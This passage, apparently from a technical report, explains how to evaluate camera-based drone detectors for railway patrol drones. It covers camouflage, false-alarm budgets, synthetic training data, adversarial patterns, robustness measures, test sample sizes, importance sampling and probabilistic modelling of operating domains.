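| Video | Whole frame only | Whole frame and segments |
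|---|---|---|
| Mavic, mountain | 0.643 | 0.989 |
| Inspire | 0.922 | 0.942 |
| Parrot Disco, distant | 0.555 | 0.868 |
| GOPR5843 | 0.337 | 0.718 |
| Phantom 4 swarm | 0.657 | 0.708 |
| Phantom 4, hillside | 0.741 | 0.499 |
| gopro_002 | 0.012 | 0.449 |
| Average | 0.552 | 0.739 |

The hillside video is the most relevant one for a railway embankment. The drone is white, fairly large and in strong contrast with the background, so by the first two measures it should be easy to detect. Examining the segments found more of the drone, but it also falsely detected many more rocks and plants, and the score fell. A background can therefore make detection difficult even when the drone stands out.

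The seven scores are probably somewhat inflated, because Laroca and colleagues moved videos between the training and validation sets partly based on how the model performed, and chose settings such as the confidence threshold by experiment. However, some low scores came from annotation errors, which they corrected. In two videos, the marked positions were apparently out of sync with the frames.

The overlap rule also penalises small drones. A predicted box 7 pixels wide that is 2 pixels too far right and 2 pixels too low has an overlap of 0.34 and counts as wrong. The same error on a box 58 pixels wide gives 0.87. The position may matter for an interceptor that has to hit the intruder, but a patrol drone that only has to turn away would have been warned in both cases.

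Laroca and colleagues tried using a second network to check each detection box and remove the false ones. It removed many false detections but also many correctly detected drones, and the overall score fell. Kaur, Battish and colleagues write in *YOLOBirDrone* (2026) that camera systems still struggle to tell drones from birds, particularly small ones. *UAV-DETR* (2026) reports that its detector fails mainly by mistaking similarly shaped birds for drones when they fly close to real ones, and by missing tiny drones in front of textured buildings.

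A patrol drone has the further disadvantage that its camera moves. *Drone vs. Bird Detection* reports that the hardest videos in the 2020 challenge were those with very distant drones and those from a moving camera. With a fixed camera, software can look for whatever moves against a still background, but on a patrol drone the background moves in the picture too.

### Drones that blend into the background

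In *UAV-CB*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of drones that are hard to distinguish from their background. They recorded two DJI models with a visible-light camera and a thermal camera side by side, then searched the recordings for frames in which the drone blended into buildings, vegetation, power lines, cloud or the ground. The dataset contains 3,442 pairs of images. The table gives the highest score for each kind of input. The last column averages scores over overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, so it gives more weight to exact boxes.

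| Input | Best detector | Score at overlap 0.5 | Average over stricter overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible light | RT-DETR | 0.734 | 0.442 |
| Thermal | RT-DETR | 0.795 | 0.492 |
| Both | LFBNet, by Huang and colleagues | 0.846 | 0.544 |

A second camera helps only if the software combines the images well. For example, one YOLO model scored 0.782 on thermal images alone but 0.728 when the researchers simply added the visible ones.

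None of these scores is a detection rate, so 0.734 doesn't mean that the detector found 73 per cent of the drones. The scores may also overstate how well the detector would work on a railway. A frame could enter the dataset only if somebody had found the drone in it. The annotators used the drone's motion and the thermal image, which is a good way to label camouflaged drones, but any drones they still couldn't find are missing. Huang and colleagues also describe how they balanced the training and test images by background, size and drone type, but don't say whether they kept frames from the same recording together. If neighbouring frames ended up in both sets, the test was easier than it looks.

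The drones were ordinary ones that happened to blend in, so the dataset shows how detectors cope with accidental camouflage. Someone who chose paint to match a particular embankment might hide a drone better.

The best evidence for an actual detection rate comes from thermal cameras. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained two generations of YOLO in several sizes on different combinations of three public datasets. Even the best configuration missed more than 40 per cent of the drones. Misses were more common for very small drones, against cluttered urban backgrounds and under thermal crossover.

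The choice of training data made more difference than the model's generation or size. In one of the datasets, CST Anti-UAV, jungle makes up about 4 per cent of the training frames but 19 per cent of the test frames. A buyer who saw only the total score would not know how much of it came from jungle frames, or how little of the training data showed jungle.

*LRDDv2* (2025) gives similar evidence for distant drones in visible light. The same YOLO model had the lowest detection rate when trained only on the Drone-vs-Bird videos, a higher rate when trained only on the new long-range dataset, and the highest when trained on both. In all three cases, the rate fell as the drone's bounding box got smaller.

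### A budget for false alarms

A detection rate means little without the number of false alarms. Average precision reflects both, but it averages over all thresholds, and a patrol drone uses only one at a time.

*Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (2026) uses a more practical method for microphones. The researchers allow either 1 or 5 per cent of drone-free recordings to cause an alarm. They set the matching threshold using background noise alone and keep it for every drone test, including one on recordings from a different source. They also report the detection rate for each distance.

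The system classifies each second of sound separately, so a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would mean about 36 false alarms an hour in constant use, and 5 per cent would mean 180. For a camera that delivers 30 frames a second, even one false detection in 10,000 frames comes to nearly 11 an hour. A real system would require several detections before raising the alarm, which reduces these numbers but also makes it easier to miss an intruder that is hard to see.

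The railway should therefore set a maximum number of alarms per patrol and ask for the detection rate on camouflaged drones with the threshold set to meet that limit. If the maker lowers the threshold for the camouflage test and raises it for the false-alarm test, the railway can't expect to get both results at the same setting.

### Why there are few training images

Drone footage is hard to get because it requires permission to fly, a suitable place and a second camera team, and weather adds to the difficulty. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) compared the public datasets and found that real images largely lack visible rain, snow or fog. Two datasets report rain or snow, but mostly show overcast skies and snow on the ground.

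Camouflage is even rarer in training data than rain, which a team will eventually record if it keeps collecting footage. A camouflaged drone appears in a training set only if someone paints one or searches a large archive for accidental cases, as Huang and colleagues did.

A dataset can contain less variety than its frame count suggests. CST Anti-UAV has about 238,000 frames at 25 frames a second. But export rules keep many thermal cameras below 9 frames a second, and Lenhard, Kels and Koch found frames that the recording equipment had repeated. If the whole dataset came from cameras under that limit, fewer than 86,000 of its frames would be distinct. Those would still come from only 220 recordings, and consecutive frames of one flight tend to look alike.

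Some thermal datasets also have text or crosshairs burnt into the images. A network could learn to rely on them, as the bear classifier relied on snow, and then do worse with a camera that doesn't add them.

When a project can afford only a few more flights, expert judgement may not be the best way to choose them. *Scarce data driven deep learning of drones via generalized data distribution space* (Li, Sun and Wei, 2023) compares networks trained on drone images collected in different ways. Images chosen by experts led to an accuracy of 91.07 per cent, compared with 94.67 for randomly chosen images and 99.42 for the paper's own method, which looks for kinds of drone that the network has not yet learned well. The images were a mixture of real and computer-drawn, so these results don't predict performance outdoors, but they suggest that an architect should check where the model is weak before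 deciding what to photograph.

### Synthetic images

Engineers have two cheaper sources of images. They can cut drones out of existing photographs and paste them into others, as Laroca and colleagues did with drones and birds, adjusting the size and checking that the colours matched the scene. Or they can render whole scenes in a game engine, which also produces exact bounding boxes around the drones, so no annotator has to draw them.

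*Beyond Clear Skies* takes the second route. Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch took 15 of the 72 flights over urban scenes from an existing synthetic dataset and rendered them again in different seasons, with rain, fog, snow or falling leaves, which produced 55,187 images. The camera positions and flight paths stayed the same, so most images have a counterpart that differs only in season and weather. If a detector finds the drone in a clear frame but misses it in the same frame with fog added, the fog caused the miss.

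Adding these images to the training data reduced both misses and false alarms on real footage. They worked best as a supplement to general synthetic images. That is a useful result, because the test was on real drones. The images still leave out a good deal:

- Simulated rain falls through the scene but leaves no droplets on the lens.
- Only 1.6 per cent of the drones are in the smallest size class, although small drones are the ones detectors miss most.
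- All the scenes are urban, so a rural embankment would be new to the model.

The dataset does not vary the drone's paint, but an engineer could use the same method to test it. The program would draw one flight along the embankment twice, first with a dark quadcopter and then with a green and brown one, and the difference in detections would measure the effect of the paint. The accuracy of this measurement would depend on how realistically the program draws brambles. If the simulated leaves are too regular, the model may detect the drone by its irregularity, which would not work outdoors.

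*SimD3* (2026) places eight bird models at various distances and heights around its synthetic drones. Synthetic images can supply thousands of views of a bird or a camouflage pattern but, as with the automated searches, someone has to think of the bird or pattern first.

Some researchers change the detector instead. Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch's YOLO-FEDER FusionNet combines an ordinary drone detector with methods for finding camouflaged objects, because standard YOLO models tend to fail when a drone blends into vegetation or buildings.

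### When an opponent chooses the input

For training purposes, camouflage is another kind of difficult visibility. Unlike fog, though, it can spread because it works, and it can spread quickly.

Suppose that 2 per cent of intruders are camouflaged at the start of the year and the share doubles every three months. By the end of the year it is 32 per cent. An engineer whose estimate of 2 per cent accurately reflected the previous year's incidents would be underestimating the share by a factor of 16 by the following January. Adding records from earlier years would make the estimate worse, because they would include more encounters from before anyone used camouflage.

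Fibre-optic drones went through a change of this kind in the war in Ukraine. Most small drones there exchanged radio signals with their pilots, so a receiver could detect them and a jammer could cut the connection. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable that carries the commands and video, so a radio detector has no control signal to find. These drones were rare at the front in early 2024, but by 2025 both sides were using them in large numbers. An estimate based on the first two years of the war would have put their share close to zero.

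The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag, but pilots accepted these drawbacks largely because jamming had made radio so unreliable. Jamming's success against common radio drones therefore helped make a rare kind common. If a railway installed a very good camera system, intruders could likewise switch to paint that is now rare. Fibre-optic drones still reflect radar, make noise and show up in pictures, so they are a difficult input for only one kind of sensor.

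An opponent can evade a detection system without knowing how its model works. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre retells a story he heard from an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent several days training a system to detect people by having Marines walk around in front of it. They then asked eight Marines to approach it undetected. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of them.

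This anecdote covers a single exercise and includes neither a count of false alarms nor a description of the detector, so it is weak evidence of how often such tricks succeed. But it exposes a gap in the measurements above. A cardboard box crossing open ground is large and has plenty of contrast, and any guard would have stopped it. The Marines succeeded because they no longer resembled the people in the training data. A bright fixed-wing intruder might be a similar case for the patrol drone, so the architect should also record how far an intruder's shape and movement differ from those in the training images.

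The exercise also supports asking outsiders to try to fool the system. In the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a committee advising the US Air Force warns that opponents can use physical camouflage, concealment and deception even if a system's computers are well protected. It recommends red-teaming, in which a group plays the opponent and looks for ways to defeat the system. A red team can be as inexpensive as eight Marines with a free afternoon. A railway could offer its maintenance staff a prize for flying a drone past the patrol unnoticed, and add every method that works to the table.

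### Evidence that hiding is difficult

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues are more reassuring about military image recognition in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They studied *adversarial attacks*, in which an opponent calculates a pattern from a neural network to make that network err. They conclude that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects are less of a risk to the US military than academic papers imply.

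The attacks worked very well on a computer, and keeping the model secret reduced their effect only slightly. A simple network's accuracy on small test images fell from 73 per cent to 8 per cent when the attacker knew everything about the network, and to 18 per cent when the attacker had to guess its design and training data.

The team then tried it outdoors. With complete knowledge of three vehicle detectors, they calculated patterns to defeat them, printed the patterns, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. When the team inserted the patterns into the images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. The printed versions disrupted detection only below about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could not resolve them from higher up. Zhang and colleagues estimate that hiding something from an aircraft at a realistic military distance could take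 a pattern the size of a football field.

None of the three detectors in the test had a category for Jeeps, two were not designed for desert, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even when it had no pattern. The resolution explanation is still convincing, and it applies even more strongly to small drones. A quadcopter 0.35 metres wide has far less room for a pattern than a Jeep, so the same camera would stop resolving the pattern's details at a much shorter distance.

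A calculated pattern works only while the camera can resolve it, whereas ordinary green and brown camouflage paint generally becomes harder to distinguish from leaves as the distance grows. RAND's result is therefore good evidence against calculated patterns, but it doesn't give an architect a reason to leave camouflage out of the table. The report itself says that opponents often have simpler methods that are cheaper and more effective. In a voice recognition test, for example, a sophisticated attack reduced correct identification of speakers from 82 to 70 per cent, while lowering the sampling rate of the recordings reduced it to 32 per cent.

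Zhang and colleagues make another argument that does apply to paint, because it concerns detection over time. They calculate that even if an attack succeeded in 99 per cent of video frames, the system would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, which is one frame in a hundred at 30 frames a second. They consider this enough for good software to follow the vehicle.

That may be true for an aircraft watching a road for an hour, but the patrol drone has less time. At 15 metres per second, an intruder covers 50 metres in 3.3 seconds, and one isolated detection would be hard to tell from a false alarm. If the patrol drone required detections in two consecutive frames, and each frame had an independent 1 per cent chance, it would wait more than five and a half minutes on average. The frames are also probably not independent. An intruder that is hard to detect in front of brambles is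 likely to be hard to detect in the next frame too, and may then be easy to detect for several seconds against the sky. Engineers should therefore measure how long the model goes without detecting an intruder, as well as the share of frames it misses.

RAND is most persuasive on what happens after someone discovers the attack. When the team added simulated reflectors to vehicles in radar images, a detector's score fell from 57 to 32 per cent. After they retrained it on such images, it scored 56 per cent. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the contest over radar in the Second World War, in which the side that recognised a failure and replaced the equipment faster gained the advantage. They expect engineers to need days or weeks to develop a countermeasure and hours to install new software. They give no fixed time for noticing the attack, because that depends on luck and on how often people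 make spot checks.

For the patrol drone, noticing the misses is likely to be the slowest stage. The Jeep's owners knew where it was, so they could count the misses. On the railway, somebody would have to review recordings of patrols on which nothing seemed to happen.

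## Calculating robustness from typical and unusual conditions

Once someone has counted the drone's misses, the railway has a detection rate for each condition on the architect's list. It must then combine those rates, and the same drone can look robust or fragile depending on which calculation engineers choose.

The example below has three conditions. All its figures are invented for illustration, and the drone uses the same alarm threshold throughout.

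| Condition | Weight | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encounter | 90% | 98% |
| Low contrast | 9.9% | 85% |
| Camouflaged intruder | 0.1% | 20% |

### Four measures

The most common summary is the average weighted by frequency. If *wᵢ* is the weight of condition *i* and *dᵢ* its detection rate, then

*average = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ = 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.099 × 0.85 + 0.001 × 0.20 = 0.966*

So the drone detects 96.6 per cent of intruders. If the architect had never thought of camouflage, the other two weights would be slightly larger and the average would be 96.7 per cent. Missing four out of five camouflaged intruders therefore lowers the score by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

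Engineers who try to raise the average can also end up working on the wrong problem. Raising the ordinary detection rate from 98 to 99 per cent adds 0.9 points to the average, while detecting every camouflaged intruder would add only 0.08. The average also depends on how often each condition occurs. If intruders switch to camouflage until it makes up 10 per cent of encounters, and the other two weights shrink in proportion, the average falls to 89.0 per cent even though the drone is unchanged.

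A second measure is the result in the worst listed condition, here 20 per cent. It is useful against an opponent because the average can't fall below it, whatever mixture of the listed conditions the intruders choose. But it doesn't account for how often each condition occurs, and it leaves out any worse condition that isn't on the list. Before anyone listed camouflage, the worst result was 85 per cent, and a better paint might bring it down to zero.

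A long list of conditions also makes the worst result look worse than it is. Suppose there are 20 conditions, the true detection rate is 90 per cent in all of them, and testers fly 20 encounters in each. There is a 59 per cent chance that at least one condition will score 75 per cent or lower by luck.

The third measure, the drop from typical to unusual conditions, is closest to the everyday meaning of robustness. From ordinary to camouflaged intruders, the detection rate drops by 98 − 20 = 78 percentage points. If an engineer instead groups low contrast and camouflage together as "unusual" and weights them by frequency, the detection rate in unusual conditions is 84.4 per cent and the drop is only about 14 points. The drop also doesn't show how well the drone performs in typical conditions, so a drone that detects 20 per cent of intruders in every condition has a drop of zero.

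None of these three takes account of what a miss costs. Expected loss does:

*expected loss per encounter = w₁(1 − d₁)c₁ + w₂(1 − d₂)c₂ + w₃(1 − d₃)c₃*

Here *cᵢ* is the cost of a miss in condition *i*. Suppose a camouflaged miss costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, perhaps because many ordinary intruders are hobbyists who have strayed over the fence, while somebody who paints a drone to match the embankment has planned an attack. Over 100,000 encounters, the railway could expect the following:

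| Condition | Encounters | Misses | Loss, in ordinary misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90,000 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Low contrast | 9,900 | 1,485 | 1,485 |
| Camouflaged | 100 | 80 | 8,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,365 | 11,285 |

Camouflage accounts for about 2 per cent of the misses and 71 per cent of the loss. This assumes that a camouflaged miss causes 100 times the loss of an ordinary one, which is a guess, but camouflage would account for more than half of the loss at any factor above about 41.

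Expected loss is still an average, so one loss of 100 units counts the same as a hundred losses of one unit. A railway that can absorb a hundred small losses may not be able to absorb one derailment. The maker should therefore report the table of separate conditions alongside whichever single figure it prefers.

### "Robustness" in drone regulation

Drone regulators use "robustness" to mean something else. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, describes in its *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) how an operator can show an aviation authority that a planned drone operation is safe enough. In this method, robustness is a property of a safeguard, such as a parachute. It combines *integrity*, how well the safeguard reduces the risk, with *assurance*, how certain anyone can be of that reduction.

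Integrity and assurance each have three levels, and the lower of the two sets the robustness. For low assurance, the applicant only has to declare that the safeguard is good enough. Medium assurance requires supporting evidence, typically from tests or operation, and high assurance requires verification by a competent third party. An excellent parachute therefore has low robustness if the only evidence for it is the manufacturer's declaration.

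A maker could truthfully advertise "high robustness" in this sense without measuring any detection rates in fog. JARUS also leaves damage to critical infrastructure to a separate assessment, made with the organisation responsible for it, so a railway would need its own analysis of the danger to its track. But the rule that the lower level decides is worth borrowing, because a 98 per cent detection rate that the maker merely asserts is weak evidence.

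### How many encounters a test needs

The figure of 20 per cent for camouflaged intruders has to come from somewhere. If testers simply recorded intruders as they arrived, the chance that 1,000 encounters would include no camouflaged drone is

*(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37*

So more than a third of such tests would produce no information about camouflage, and most of the others would include only one or two examples.

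Now suppose an improved drone is ready, and the railway wants to show that it misses fewer than 10 per cent of camouflaged intruders. The railway wants 95 per cent confidence, which means that a drone with a miss rate of 10 per cent or more should have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the true miss rate is 10 per cent, the drone detects *n* camouflaged intruders in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. The test therefore needs

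*0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9 = 28.4*

That makes 29 camouflaged encounters without a miss. If one intruder in 1,000 is camouflaged, testers would need 29,000 random encounters on average to meet 29 camouflaged intruders. With exactly 29,000 encounters, their chance of meeting that many would be little better than 50 per cent, and for a 95 per cent chance they would need about 38,000. A line with ten intruders a year would take about 2,900 years to produce 29,000 encounters.

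The 29-encounter test is short, but it fails many good drones. A drone that misses only 5 per cent of camouflaged intruders, half the permitted rate, would get through 29 encounters without a miss only 23 per cent of the time. If the railway allows one miss, the test needs 46 encounters. The railway has to choose the rule before the flights, because a tester who keeps flying after each miss until the results look good will eventually pass a bad drone.

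The calculation also assumes that each encounter is sampled independently from all possible camouflaged encounters. Flying one painted quadcopter past the same bush 29 times in an afternoon is closer to repeating a single encounter. A better test would vary the paint, background, distance and light.

For smaller miss rates, the number of encounters required without a miss is roughly 3 divided by the rate. A system that may miss only one person in a million would need about three million tests without a miss. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) compares autonomous systems with military equipment containing explosives or propellants, for which the limit on a catastrophic failure is typically one chance in a million or in ten million. Engineers cannot show by testing alone that equipment meets such a limit, so they build an argument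 from analysis and all their other evidence.

### Staged tests and reweighting

The railway can paint its own drones to test detection of camouflaged intruders instead of waiting for real ones. Suppose the testers go back to the original drone and stage 1,000 encounters, of which 400 are ordinary, 400 have low contrast and 200 involve a camouflaged drone. If the results match the rates in the example, the original drone detects the intruder in 392 of the ordinary encounters, 340 of the low-contrast ones and 40 of the camouflaged ones.

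That comes to 772 detections, or 77.2 per cent, which reflects the mix of conditions in the test plan more than the drone's performance. To estimate the detection rate in service, the engineer applies the weights from the first table to the rate in each condition. The result is again 96.6 per cent.

Statisticians measure the likely size of the sampling error by the *standard error*. For a reweighted average it is

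*√( w₁²d₁(1 − d₁)/n₁ + w₂²d₂(1 − d₂)/n₂ + w₃²d₃(1 − d₃)/n₃ )*

where *nᵢ* is the number of encounters in condition *i*. The table compares the staged test with 1,000 random encounters.

| Quantity | True value | Standard error, random | Standard error, staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average detection rate | 96.6% | 0.57 points | 0.65 points |
| Expected loss per encounter | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.007 |

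Staged testing is slightly worse for estimating the average, because it takes flights away from the ordinary encounters that dominate the average. Random testing is nearly useless for estimating expected loss. Most of the loss comes from a kind of encounter that appears about once in the whole random test, so the estimate depends on whether that one intruder got through. Random testing would need about 158,000 encounters to match the staged test.

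Reweighting doesn't work for a condition that was never tested, because the engineer would have to multiply its weight by a detection rate that nobody has measured. The Department of Defense lists unknown performance in untested scenarios among the problems that AI components introduce. The method also assumes that staged encounters resemble real ones in the same condition. A test pilot told to stay within the patrol area, at a safe distance from the fence, may fly more predictably than an intruder.

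### Importance sampling

In a simulator, engineers can do the same thing for every factor at once. Instead of drawing encounters with their natural frequencies, the program draws difficult ones more often and corrects for this afterwards. The estimate of the failure probability is

*P̂ = (1/N) × [ f(x₁)p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + f(x_N)p(x_N)/q(x_N) ]*

Each *x* is one simulated encounter, and *N* is the number of encounters. The function *f* is 1 if the drone fails and 0 if it doesn't. Each encounter has probability *p* of occurring in service, and the simulator draws it with probability *q*, which engineers call the *proposal distribution*. In the staged test above, each ordinary encounter likewise counts 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 2.25 times, and each camouflaged one counts 0.001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.005 times.

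Without this correction, when *q* equals *p*, estimating the probability of a rare failure takes many runs. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that a probability of 0.001 takes ten million runs to estimate with a relative error of 1 per cent.

Suppose, for illustration, that the patrol drone fails whenever the sun is directly behind the intruder and there is also rain on the lens. Each happens in one encounter in 100, independently of the other, so both happen in one in 10,000. A simulator that draws each of them half the time produces the combination in a quarter of its runs. Every failure then counts

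*(0.01 × 0.01) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.0004*

About 250 of 1,000 runs will fail, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0004 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0001, which is correct. Its standard error is about 5.5 per cent of that value. Plain sampling would need 3.3 million runs to be as precise.

Choosing *q* is the difficult part. The ideal proposal distribution contains only failures, in the proportions in which they would occur in service, and would give the failure probability with no sampling error. But engineers can't write this distribution down, because its formula includes the probability they are trying to find. They have to approximate it, which requires finding many failures first, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). Adaptive stress testing can find some of them.

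A bad choice can produce an answer that is wrong but looks precise. Suppose the drone in the example also fails in a certain kind of fog, which occurs in one encounter in 10,000. Nobody knew this when setting up the simulator, so it draws that fog at its natural rate. The true failure probability is now about 0.0002, but most sets of 1,000 runs will contain no failure in fog under otherwise normal conditions, and the estimate will stay near 0.0001 with the same small standard error. In about one set in 40, such a failure will occur and be weighted as almost four failures, raising the estimate to about 0.004, or 20 times the true value.

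For this reason, the proposal distribution often needs several separate peaks, one for each way of failing. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) develops two learning algorithms for this purpose. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) likewise combines a search for new failures with an estimate of how often they occur. Both approaches still need *p*. If the simulator's builders assume that one intruder in 1,000 wears camouflage and the true figure is one in ten, a well-chosen *q* will speed up the calculation but won't correct the error.

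### Attaching probabilities to the domain

Three weights are easy to write down, but the architect's seven-row table has 128 combinations. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes a way to give every combination a probability without filling in a huge table by hand. Its main example is a driverless train.

Wiesbrock starts with an ontology, a structured description of the things that can occur in the domain, their properties and how they are related. Each property has a few classes, so wind might be calm, weak, moderate or strong. Choosing one class for every property produces an abstract test case. He assigns a probability to each test case and calls the result a *probabilistically extended ontology*.

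The engineer specifies how often each class occurs on its own and how the properties depend on one another. Software then calculates a probability for each combination, fitting both inputs as closely as possible. For example, one of Wiesbrock's rules is that snow never falls in warm weather. Suppose, for illustration, that snow falls 5 per cent of the time and the weather is cold 20 per cent of the time. If the model treated snow and temperature as independent, it would predict snow in warm weather 4 per cent of the time. With the rule, the overall rates of snow and cold stay the same, but the model predicts cold with snow 5 per cent of the time, cold without snow 15 per cent, and warm weather without snow 80 per cent.

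Looser relations are handled similarly. High-speed lines tend to have long sections and gentle curves, so the engineer marks the relation between the type of line and its curves as roughly linear and can add random variation. The program then draws abstract test cases according to their probabilities and fills in specific numbers. For example, it might assign a speed of 87 kilometres per hour to a "fast" vehicle, defined as one travelling at 50 to 150 kilometres per hour.

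Wiesbrock says engineers should keep dividing the domain until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all the test cases in a class. "Camouflaged intruder" in the example above would not meet this criterion, since it covers every distance and background. He concedes that hardly anyone could carry out such a refinement systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the model as fine as possible. The drawback of finer classes is that each contains fewer tests.

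### One system with three accuracies

To explain why the probabilities matter, Wiesbrock imagines a program that distinguishes dogs from cats. It recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs, and its maker has promised a customer in Germany 90 per cent accuracy. The customer hires two testers, each of whom chooses 1,000 pictures.

| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
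| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| German proportions | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

One tester would approve the program and the other would reject it, although both measured correctly. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and if both testers had weighted their results by that ratio, they would have agreed on 90.7 per cent.

Even that figure depends on the assumption that the three-to-four ratio of animals also holds for the pictures, which determine the program's accuracy. A camera in a park will record mostly dogs, because their owners walk them there. Similarly, if the railway's security officer estimates that one *intruder* in 1,000 is camouflaged, but those intruders come back five times as often as the others, nearly one *encounter* in 200 will be with a camouflaged drone.

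Wiesbrock also gives an example in which the proportions are right but meeting the requirement on average is still unacceptable. A system must miss no more than one in 100 million people on the track. It misses people with light skin at a hundredth of that rate and people with dark skin at twice that rate. If the groups are equal in size, the average just about meets the requirement. He proposes setting the requirement for each group separately and drawing test cases from the model with the group held fixed. An architect could likewise fix "camouflaged" and let the light, distance and background vary as they would for camouflaged intruders.

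### Wiesbrock's stopping rules

A tester also has to know when to stop. Wiesbrock gives two rules for randomly drawn test cases. The first sets the number of tests from the precision the tester wants:

*n ≥ (z/d)² × p̂*

Here *p̂* is the measured failure rate, *d* is the permitted error in either direction, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Suppose the railway accepts an overall miss rate of at most 5 per cent, and the drone's measured rate is 3.4 per cent. With *d* at one percentage point, the rule requires about 1,300 encounters. The drone passes because its measured rate is below 4 per cent, which is the limit minus the permitted error.

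This rule is for large samples and does not work when there are no failures. If the drone has missed nothing so far, *p̂* is zero and the formula gives zero as the required number of tests, so a tester could stop after the first detection. The calculation that gave 29 encounters works in that case.

The second rule limits two mistakes, rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one. If *p₀* is the highest acceptable failure rate and *p* is the rate the tester expects, then

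*n ≥ ( z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)) )² ÷ (p − p₀)²*

The values of *z₁* and *z₂* depend on the permitted risk of each mistake, and both are 1.645 for a risk of 5 per cent. Wiesbrock suggests planning for a system whose failure rate is about half the limit. If the limit on the miss rate for camouflaged intruders is 10 per cent and the expected rate is 5 per cent, the rule gives 291 encounters. That is ten times as many as 29, but a drone with a 5 per cent miss rate now passes about 95 per cent of the time instead of 23 per cent.

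Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, work out an example of such a rule for a single class with a claimed failure rate of 5 per cent, give or take half a percentage point. It requires 9,326 tests, of which at most 513 may fail, and even then a false claim could pass up to one time in five. Applying the rule to each of 128 combinations would take nearly 1.2 million tests. They therefore recommend combining the results from all the classes by weight, as in the staged test, so that the claim does not have to be proved from any single class alone.

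### Representative tests and combinatorial tests

Wiesbrock wants tests to include critical and normal situations in proportion to how often they occur. His main target is combinatorial testing, which engineers developed for ordinary software with many settings. Its aim is to include every combination of a few factors at least once, in as few tests as possible. Four tests are enough to cover every pair of values for three factors:

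| Test | Sun | Weather | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Dry | Sky |
| 2 | High | Rain | Embankment |
| 3 | Low | Dry | Embankment |
| 4 | Low | Rain | Sky |

Low sun appears once with rain and once with dry weather, and every other pair of conditions also appears once. For seven factors with two values each, six well-chosen tests cover all the pairs, compared with 128 for every full combination. But none of the four tests above combines low sun, rain and an embankment, so they would miss a failure that needs all three.

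*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) contrasts combinatorial testers, who use set theory to identify missing combinations, with machine-learning researchers, who usually compare probability distributions. Combinatorial testers also have to divide continuous factors such as distance into a few bands.

The argument for this approach is that it finds failures random tests are likely to miss. If a low sun and rain each occur in 5 per cent of encounters, independently, a random set of 200 encounters has a 61 per cent chance of containing no encounter with both. The four tests above are certain to include that combination. *Smoke Testing for Machine Learning* (2020) provides some evidence from a related problem. It reports that trying combinations of settings is important for finding bugs in machine-learning algorithms, though it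 varied software settings, not possible sensor readings.

Wiesbrock objects that a pass rate from combinatorial tests is unrelated to conditions in the place where the system will work. Two of the four tests have a low sun, whether that happens on the line every day or twice a year. Wiesbrock and Großmann tested this argument with a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians, such as age. Its developer put its accuracy at about 95.5 per cent. Test sets that gave every combination equal weight produced clearly different results. Sets that followed the frequency of each attribute came much closer to the developer's figure, and it made little difference whether the frequencies came from the data or from estimates based on web statistics and the researchers' own experience. Modelling the dependencies between attributes brought the results closer still.

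The rough estimates worked encouragingly well, but Wiesbrock and Großmann drew all their test sets from the network's training images. Agreement with the developer's figure shows that the method can reproduce a number when both calculations use the same images, but not that either number would hold on a street. In his 2026 report, Wiesbrock says the next step is to test the method in detail on a specific AI system and compare it with conventional methods.

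Sparrow and colleagues object to representative testing for the more basic reason that the frequencies are likely to be unknown even without an adversary. They would rather testers search efficiently for areas where the system has problems.

Wiesbrock's claim is sound for statements of overall accuracy, because no number of chosen combinations can show that the drone detects 96.6 per cent of intruders in service. The claim is less convincing as a reason to avoid combinatorial tests. He argues that a single wrong answer doesn't make an AI system defective, since every such system makes mistakes and engineers can't correct one as they would a faulty line of code. But missing a camouflaged drone in 160 of 200 encounters is more than an isolated mistake, and engineers can respond with new training images or another sensor without knowing how common such drones are.

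Combinatorial testing is also weaker for these systems because their behaviour is statistical. In ordinary software, a combination that works once will usually work again. But a drone with an 85 per cent detection rate in some combination will probably pass a single test of it, so the tester has to repeat each combination many times before passing is good evidence of reliability. Testing the seven factors with 29 encounters for each of the six combinations would take 174 flights.

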